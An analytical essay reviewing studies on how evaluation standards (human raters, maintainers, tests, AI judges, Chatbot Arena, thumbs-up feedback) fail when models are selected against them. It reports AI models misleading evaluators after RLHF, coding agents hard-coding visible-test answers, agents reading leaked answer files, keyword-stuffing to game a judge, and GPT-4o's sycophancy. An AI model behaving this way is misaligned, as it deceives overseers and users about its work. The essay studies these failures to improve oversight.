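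These experiments mostly concern what raters miss before any selection based on their ratings. One hint about the effect of training came from Llama 2, which its developer had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. It sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

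### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly studied the effect of training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained small models against stand-ins for human approval, using two reward models for the questions and the two easiest available tests for the programs. They chose easy tests because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple ones.

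Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers, with 3 minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged programs, with 10 minutes per program.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
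| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the model was trained, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the first reward model, evaluators' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They weren't being careless, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward wrong programs could pass all of them.

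This is weaker evidence for decay than it appears, because the training was unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut each passage to a few hundred words, and that the remaining text lacked the answer in about 87 percent of cases. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. As a result, the training could teach the language model little except how to sound convincing.

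Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the one with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study. They also found that about 30 percent of the problem descriptions in the program-writing task were cut short, a milder version of the same flaw.

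In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers reply that many developers shorten long inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to read long articles. The second point is reasonable for raters with three minutes, but it does not explain why a developer would hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

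Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence about current systems. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, people did accept more wrong outputs after the training. The dispute is about how often ordinary training has that effect. It most likely does when the model can't get the right answer or earns no extra reward for it. That condition arose by accident from the code in 2024, but it could become common as models take on work that raters cannot check. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists and has already caused problems in products trained on user feedback.

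### Experts

Experts should be harder to mislead, but there is very little evidence about what happens when developers select outputs by whether experts approve of them. A good experiment would train a model on the verdicts of experts who had plenty of time, then compare those verdicts with something more reliable. The Python students are the closest case, but they had only ten minutes each and did not provide the training reward.

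Software projects provide some indirect evidence about expert judgment, because experienced programmers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge, or accept. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. The researchers measured the speed of 30 merged changes and found that 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Approval therefore did not guarantee a faster program, though these figures alone do not show whether the changes that maintainers rejected would have done worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a change also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had done anything.

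Some approvals may involve little expert judgment. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI-written changes to build code, the scripts that assemble a program from its parts. Developers merged 61 percent of them, usually immediately after automated checks passed and without edits. Such approval is hardly a separate standard from the checks.

Experts are also inconsistent. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent. Reviewers may also react to who wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed automated checks without asking for an explanation. For changes that reorganize code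 without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI system had written the change, and 21 were more willing. This suspicion may be justified if AI-written code has more hidden faults, but it means that a verdict partly depends on who the reviewer thinks wrote the code. The survey found no evidence that more experienced reviewers were different.

### Automated tests

METR mainly wanted to find out how reliably passing tests indicates that code is acceptable. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, scores a model's code by running tests on it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

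The allowance divides the share of a model's changes that maintainers accept by the 68 percent, so an acceptance rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. On average, adjusted acceptance was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and unadjusted acceptance was 35 points below. The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid change. METR found only one such issue among the 27 where maintainers looked at changes that had failed.

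Maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code and not fixing the problem. A change that does not fix the problem is a failure under any interpretation of what the maintainers want. Style is more debatable, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of those objections. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

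If developers' pursuit of the benchmark were making it less reliable, the gap between how often solutions pass the tests and how often maintainers accept them should grow over time. METR estimated that it grew by 9.6 points a year. But when only models that were the best available at their release are counted, the estimate falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so this is very weak evidence that the benchmark is becoming less reliable.

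*SpecBench* (2026) examines selection more directly. Coding agents build software from a specification and repeatedly revise it against visible tests, while a second set of tests stays hidden. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task. Success on the hidden tests was lower, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Some agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. Others stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of building what the specification described.

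Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers put the number at 249. Some tests required details that were not in the instructions, and others checked too little to detect missing work.

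Models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80.3 percentage points must come from broken tasks. The model may have passed them by guessing unstated requirements, or the tests may have accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### AI judges that agree on average and choose badly

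Suppose the medical company's AI judge gives about 90 points to every answer about a sprained ankle and about 50 to every answer about a rare disease, and physicians' scores follow the same pattern. The two sets of scores would correlate strongly, but the judge would not help pick the best of four answers about an ankle, as best-of-n sampling requires.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a less extreme case of this. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Its scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices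 would have brought.

Part of the trouble was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of pairs tied. On one set of pairs, having the judge compare two responses directly instead of scoring each alone raised its share of the possible gain from 21 to 61 percent. This advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed computing budget.

A careless check can make a judge look much better than this. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses to the data raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling decent responses apart. Some judges do choose well more often than others. In a comparison of five judges on 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69 percent of the possible gain and Llama 3.3 only 19 percent. Landesberg concedes that the reference labels are proxies for quality, but found the same kind of mismatch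 on math problems with objectively correct answers. These results show an existing weakness rather than decay, since nobody trained a model against the judge. The weakness does harm once a developer uses the judge to select responses.

### Six rounds of calibration

A developer who finds such a weakness will probably try to correct the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of attempts to do this. The judge rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5, and after each round the developers compared its ratings with reference scores and changed its instructions or output format.

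| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for server code that leaks memory | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in interface code | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

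The paper's explanation is that a judge can ignore advice in its instructions, but a format that puts the reasons first prevents it from choosing a score and then justifying it. This is plausible, but the successful round gained only three directories over the original instructions, which could easily be chance. The smaller average error is slightly better evidence.

The reference scores were also less reliable than they looked, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. A judge tuned on 15 directories matched the human scores 80 percent of the time on those directories, but agreement was only 51.9 percent across all 54. If these were the same 15 that the engineers scored, agreement on the rest was about 41 percent. The judge may have overfitted to the 15, or the imitation scores may have been worse, and we can't tell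 which from these figures.

The same paper reports a clear case of decay. In a system for reviewing contracts, an optimizer rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise the pass rate from a judge that assessed the agent's explanations. The judge was more likely to pass explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. This is one incident from one company's systems, though it involved a real judge and task.

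In another incident, a software error labeled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the problem, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the agent's tax rules. The human reviewer's written comment had described the problem correctly.

### How the failures came to light

| Standard | What it missed before selection | What selection did | What revealed the failure |
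|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Factual errors, especially in confident text | Made wrong answers more convincing, at least when the model could not learn right ones | The researchers' own fact-checking, answer keys |
| Experts | Changes that did not make software faster | Little direct evidence | Measurements of speed |
| Automated tests | Poor style, unsolved problems, damage to other code | Produced code that passed visible tests and failed hidden ones | Maintainers, hidden tests |
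| AI judges | Which response to a prompt was best | Filled explanations with favored keywords | Reference labels, a separate measure of precision |

In every row, someone found the failure by using another standard, as the fourth premise of the regress argument requires, but those standards had weaknesses too. The answer keys for the long passages came from three to five people per question, who had no time limit but could still be wrong. Researchers usually validate AI judges by their correlation with human judgments, which may not be valid themselves, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. In one widely used set of summaries, the original raters compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale. Later studies gave AI judges different definitions of fluency and different scales, then treated agreement with the old ratings as a sign of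 quality.

The pattern in the last column is weaker evidence than it seems, because published studies can only report failures that some standard revealed. We therefore cannot use these studies to estimate how many errors all four standards share, which are the errors that matter most to the regress.

The studies undermine the idea that each standard needs a better one above it. Maintainers found faults in code that had passed tests, and measurements revealed faults in code that maintainers had passed, so neither kind of check is the higher standard. A check has to be more reliable than the one it corrects only on the point in dispute. Timing a program is a hopeless way to judge code in general but a very good way to tell whether the program runs faster, which was the only question in that case.

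It also helps that an error is often easier to confirm than to find. In one of the code directories, an AI judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library with production passwords written into it. Once someone points out the passwords, anyone can check that they are there without having to trust that person.

People can use even a faulty standard to detect a failure if they know about the fault. Some of the contract-reviewing agents found old result files containing the answers and scored 100 percent on 47 cases. Without the files, the score was 68.1 percent. The reference answer for one case wrongly treated an ordinary period as a fatal violation, so no agent could have passed it without seeing the answer. The perfect score therefore revealed the cheating, and the developers now deliberately include such cases.

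This kind of correction works better for errors that people can point to than for matters of taste, as the maintainers showed by rejecting a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. In nearly all these studies, the standard that revealed the failure had not been a target. The agents in SpecBench could not see the hidden tests, and nobody had trained the models in METR's study on those maintainers' reviews. Training on such reviews might make them less useful as a check, but no experiment here measures by how much. The reviews could also change without such training, since METR expects that maintainers may shift their standards as agents write and review more of the code.

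## Leaderboards and live user feedback as targets

Companies have competed for places on public leaderboards for years, with far more money and reputation at stake than in any experiment on raters or judges. One leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, also served as the final check on a benchmark for reward models, so we can study a real chain of standards in which one is used to check another.

### Checking a reward model benchmark against users' votes

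The original RewardBench's creators called for more research on whether its scores predicted the results of training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores had become associated with worse training results. They also objected that benchmark designers often produce wrong answers by deliberately spoiling good ones, so the mistakes don't resemble those of language models.

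Their alternative, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, where a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The other contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and programs marked each response right or wrong.

To test whether PPE is predictive, Frick and colleagues had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices. They then entered the nine trained models in the Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. The trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, and the original model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward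 models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, brought no improvement.

A reward model's accuracy on the Arena votes was the best predictor of the trained model's score, with a correlation of 0.77. Its ability to rank whole language models barely predicted that score. Its results in its weakest categories were a better predictor than its average, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weak area.

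With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many possible predictors, so the best one probably did well partly by luck. Four of the researchers had helped build the two reward models that came first, though the voters couldn't see which model was which.

A more serious problem is that the PPE votes and the final check both came from Arena users. If those users like long lists, a reward model that favors them will do well on both, and the correlation will look like evidence of validity. Shared style preferences may have contributed to the correlation, because when Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the votes predicted them slightly less well, while the right-or-wrong questions predicted them as well as before.

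### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had been testing many unreleased models on the Arena and publishing only the scores they chose. Their data covered about 2 million votes and 243 models. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Including a separate leaderboard for questions about images, Meta's total was 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

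The advantage is the same one the lab had when it tested 20 reward models and kept the best. If 27 variants are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Variants usually differ, though, so a company also gains by finding the one voters actually prefer. Unlike the measurement error, that gain would remain after a million more votes.

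Singh and colleagues tried the strategy with models from Cohere, a company that employs several of them and competes on the Arena. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. They also simulated the strategy, but reported the boost inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

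Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the simulation showed nothing about real scores because Singh and colleagues had picked the amount of variation arbitrarily. It estimated the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It added that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped. It also said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

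Because the error margins overlap, the 17-point difference could be luck, but that would support Singh and colleagues' objection that a company can keep a lucky score. With error margins of about 21 points, a company that tests two identical copies of a model and publishes the better score gains about 6 points on average.

Arena's estimate of 11 points is more informative. Luck alone would add that much over 50 tests if each score had a standard error of about 5 points, which is roughly right for 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6 percent of the time instead of 50 against an otherwise equal opponent. But the estimate seems to leave out the gain from real differences between variants. Arena does not regard that gain as a distortion, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Whether the gain is a distortion depends on how well the votes reflect what people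 want from a model, and collecting more votes cannot settle that.

The version of Llama 4 that did so well on the Arena was not the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena described the tested version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's first answer to Singh and colleagues was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that this still lets a company test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest. He wanted a footnote for the top model listing how many variants the company had tried and how they scored.

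Companies can also learn from the prompts that Arena users send them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had together received 62.8 percent of the site's data. In January 2025, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. To see how much the data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of training data.

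| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult Arena prompts. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A chatbot can get much better at answering users' questions without getting better at multiple choice, so Singh and colleagues seem too quick to take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting.

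### What Arena changed, and what votes leave out

Arena tightened several rules over the following months. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began removing repeated prompts more strictly in July 2025, which discards about 10 percent of votes, and added a filter in September against users who vote in statistically odd ways. On September 18, Arena also began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if its developer had tested it anonymously. The label stayed until enough new votes arrived after the model's release.

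Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three, but Arena did neither. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating stabilizes. A company that wants a published score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which would rule out a repeat of the Llama 4 case.

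Fresh votes are a good remedy for luck, although they only dilute a lucky score if the old votes still count. An 11-point bonus from luck on 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes and to 1 point after 30,000 more.

Leaderboards based on user votes don't correct for errors that voters don't notice. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, according to its *Product Changelog*. AI agents had searched the web to check more than 2 million claims from models' responses. Arena found only a weak positive relation between a model's accuracy and its popularity with voters, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models by votes lost points as accuracy received more weight. Nearly every company's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate.

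This is strong evidence of a validity gap in the votes, and it comes from the organization that collects them. It is weaker evidence of decay, because nobody knows how accuracy would have changed if companies had ignored the leaderboard. Accuracy alone would also be a poor standard, since a model can avoid false claims by saying nothing useful. Arena therefore combines accuracy with votes, giving accuracy a default weight of 25 percent.

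Later that month Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to score new models before enough people have voted. Arena users had earlier helped to check reward models, and now a reward model was being used in place of their votes. For models released after the training data ended in April 2026, Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval and live votes. It suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. But developers had not chosen the models in this test by their AutoEval scores. The correlation could be lower among models shortlisted this way, for the same reason that M and G were less closely related among the top drafts.

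### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can also vote by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI used these votes in training an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the checks that failed.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the clicks probably made the problem worse. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

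Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and decided to release the update.

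OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now describes the launch as a mistake.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. It counted thumbs-up clicks, choices between responses and how much people used the model. An error caused by users' liking for agreement would look like success in both. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

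The testers' unease was justified, but one case is little evidence that such impressions are reliable. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI also did not report an experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and kept the other changes, so it is making an informed guess when it blames that signal.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even if A/B tests look good. The new tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but the company still depends on testers' impressions and on what happens after release to find failures that nobody has thought to test for.

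### Test questions in the training data

Fixed questions can fail as a standard in a simpler way, when they and their answers end up in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests for this in four base models, language models that have had only their initial training on huge amounts of text. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some continued with other questions from the same test set and their correct answers. One reproduced a misspelling of "example" from the original.

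The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a coding test | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
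| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved a leaked problem anyway. The published figures allow a rough check of how much memorization helped. ERNIE leaked 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and got about 86 percent of the remaining problems right, compared with 91 percent of the whole set. It leaked 85.4 percent of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and got 97 percent of the remaining questions right, compared with 99 percent overall. Either memorization added only a few points, or ERNIE had also been trained on many of the questions it did not write out. It may not deserve last place, but its scores on these tests are no longer good evidence of how it would handle new problems.

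Even hidden tests may leak into training data. Terminal-Bench grades coding agents with tests they cannot see. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements found only in those tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. The model may have guessed them, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges. In a separate experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited tasks to contradict hidden rules, and the model kept following the old rules, which is harder to explain as guessing. Hidden tests exposed the lookup tables in SpecBench, but they can do this only while they stay out of training data.

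### Tests that survived years of heavy use

Older machine learning benchmarks held up much better. Entrants in Kaggle's prediction competitions can submit repeatedly and watch their position on a public ranking, yet Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found little overfitting when they compared that ranking with the final one, which uses fresh data. Most exceptions had a small test set or differences between the public and final data. Any overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point.

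In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, describes a similar pattern for image datasets. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, yet popular models rank in largely the same order there as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

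Accuracy figures do not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore concludes that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about which of two models is better than to claims about how often either will be wrong.

Several things probably protected these tests, including their size. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so luck moves the score of a model with 75 percent accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would gain about 0.6 points. Rankings are also more reliable than scores because a fault that inflates every model's score equally doesn't change their order. Kaggle entrants had little reason to overfit, since the public ranking did not decide who won. An organizer can also restrict what entrants learn from each submission, as the Ladder algorithm does. Hardt himself concludes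 that the field got away with its habits "mostly by sheer luck".

Hardt does not expect language model benchmarks to be as stable, partly because training prepares some models for a test more than others. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material before testing it. Another difficulty is that language model rankings often combine many tasks, and adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order of the models at the top. Combining tasks should at least make a ranking harder to game, though ERNIE's leaks were spread across code, math, science and general knowledge.

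### Replication and the validity gap

The Kaggle and ImageNet results are good evidence against the idea that repeated use alone makes a test unreliable. Leakage is an exception, but it is still a form of test-set overfitting, and new questions would correct the scores.

If a benchmark measures something other than what people want, new test questions won't fix it. Suppose a hospital sponsors a Kaggle competition to predict which patients will return within a month, but wants to know whose return it could prevent. The public and final rankings might agree perfectly, and the winning model could still be useless for prevention. ImageNot is a tougher test than a second sample from the same source because its images are so different from the originals. But it also scores models by whether they match a label, so it cannot show whether matching labels is what people need.

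Arena's rankings are highly reproducible but have a large validity gap. A reward model trained on old votes could predict how new models would rank with a correlation above 0.98, yet the votes were only weakly related to factual accuracy. Similarly, if OpenAI had included ten times as many users in its A/B test of the GPT-4o update, it would probably have found the same approval with a smaller margin of error. People discovered both problems by looking at things the original measures did not count. Arena checked individual claims, and OpenAI looked at how the model treated people who were angry or in doubt.

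## Using several different standards at once

The way Arena and OpenAI found their problems suggests a reply to the regress argument. Perhaps developers don't need a gold standard if they use several standards whose errors have different causes and rely on them where they agree. This is usually called triangulation. Suppose the crowd likes confident answers, physicians like clinical wording, and hospital records miss patients who stayed at home. If an answer does well by all three standards, none of these faults alone can explain the result.

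### Methods that fail for different reasons

One source of the idea is *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), co-written by the Donald Campbell who formulated Campbell's law. Campbell and Fiske distinguished reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Two crowds that give the same labels under the same instructions show reliability, while a crowd that agrees with hospital records is closer to showing validity.

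"Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix" (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The test was unreliable, which accounts for some of the weak agreement, but the children also seem to have recorded one general impression of each classmate four times. A developer can look for the same pattern by having a crowd and an AI judge each rate accuracy and friendliness. If the crowd's accuracy ratings correlate more strongly with its own friendliness ratings than with the judge's accuracy ratings, they are probably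 a poor measure of accuracy.

The philosopher William Wimsatt generalized the idea to all of science in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), where a result is robust if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it. He compares a chain of reasoning with several parallel routes to a conclusion. If each of ten steps in a chain has a 5 percent chance of error, the chain is sound only 60 percent of the time. If three independent routes each fail 20 percent of the time, all three fail together only 0.8 percent of the time. Triangulation uses standards as parallel routes rather than as links in a chain, which is how the regress argument treats them.

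Wimsatt also warns of illusory robustness, where supposedly independent routes to a conclusion share a fault. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models of evolution, built by biologists with differing sympathies, implied that selection between whole groups of organisms should rarely matter. Then an experiment on flour beetles found that such selection could be powerful. The experimenter identified five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each working against group selection. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five. A thirteenth model would probably have agreed with the others, so it took an experiment to expose the mistake.

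Philosophers still disagree about what kind of independence is needed. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that it isn't enough for methods to depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. A physician and an AI judge are physically very different, but they may share a mistake if the judge learned medicine from physicians' writing. Jonah Schupbach thinks that definitions based on probability are also inadequate, and prefers an account in which diverse evidence works by ruling out alternative explanations. A developer following that account would ask what else could explain the good scores so far. If both the crowd and the judge might be favoring answers just for being longer, comparing answers of equal length is more useful than hiring a second crowd.

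### How thermometers improved without true temperatures

Scientists faced a version of the regress when they began to measure temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. Suppose someone marks 0 and 100 degrees on mercury, alcohol and water thermometers by putting them in freezing and boiling water. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To choose between them, one must know how each liquid expands with temperature, but finding that out requires a thermometer that one already trusts.

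In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another, made with a different glass, read 360.5. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of one another even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. The test gave him a reason to reject mercury at high temperatures without knowing any true temperature. It did not prove that air thermometers were right, because two types could each pass and still disagree with each other.

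Other scientists relied on agreement between different types of instrument. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device to find the freezing point of mercury. Their readings converged on about −40 degrees, although none of the instruments had a secure foundation at such temperatures. Similarly, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics rejected his results using methods that were no better established. NYU quotes Chang's verdict that the "main strength" of the critics' standards "was in their agreement with each other".

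Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Scientists accept an imperfect standard for the time being, use it to develop a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. This is strong evidence that fallible standards can improve without a gold standard.

Agreement among different standards is much weaker evidence when a system is being selected to score well on them. Ordinary temperature measurement avoids this problem because temperature does not respond to being measured. But suppose someone trains a heating system to make every thermometer in a house read 20 degrees. The system might learn to blow warm air at the thermometers and leave the rooms cold. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers on the same wall would then agree, but all of them would be wrong about the temperature of the rooms. Wimsatt conjectures that any rule of thumb can be made to fail once someone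 understands how it works. Training can find such failures without any understanding, by reinforcing whatever scores well.

### Testing an AI judge against itself

Regnault's test has a close counterpart for AI judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which tests judges without human labels. It has 650 questions, each with two sets of six answers. The judge compares every pair of answers in a set twice, with the order swapped the second time. SAGE measures how often the verdict depends on the order, and how many verdicts would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict has to change.

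In the harder set, all six answers came from the same model, as they would in best-of-n sampling. The two best judges of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in their preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Human evaluators were also inconsistent, on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

When a judge gives two contradictory verdicts, at least one must be wrong, but a judge can also be consistent and wrong every time. A program that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on both of SAGE's measures, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change their lengths, and lengths always form a ranking. Feng and colleagues also found that judges reversed themselves 16 percent less often if they first wrote their own criteria for the question. That may have made them more accurate, or it may have made them apply the same mistaken criteria more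 consistently.

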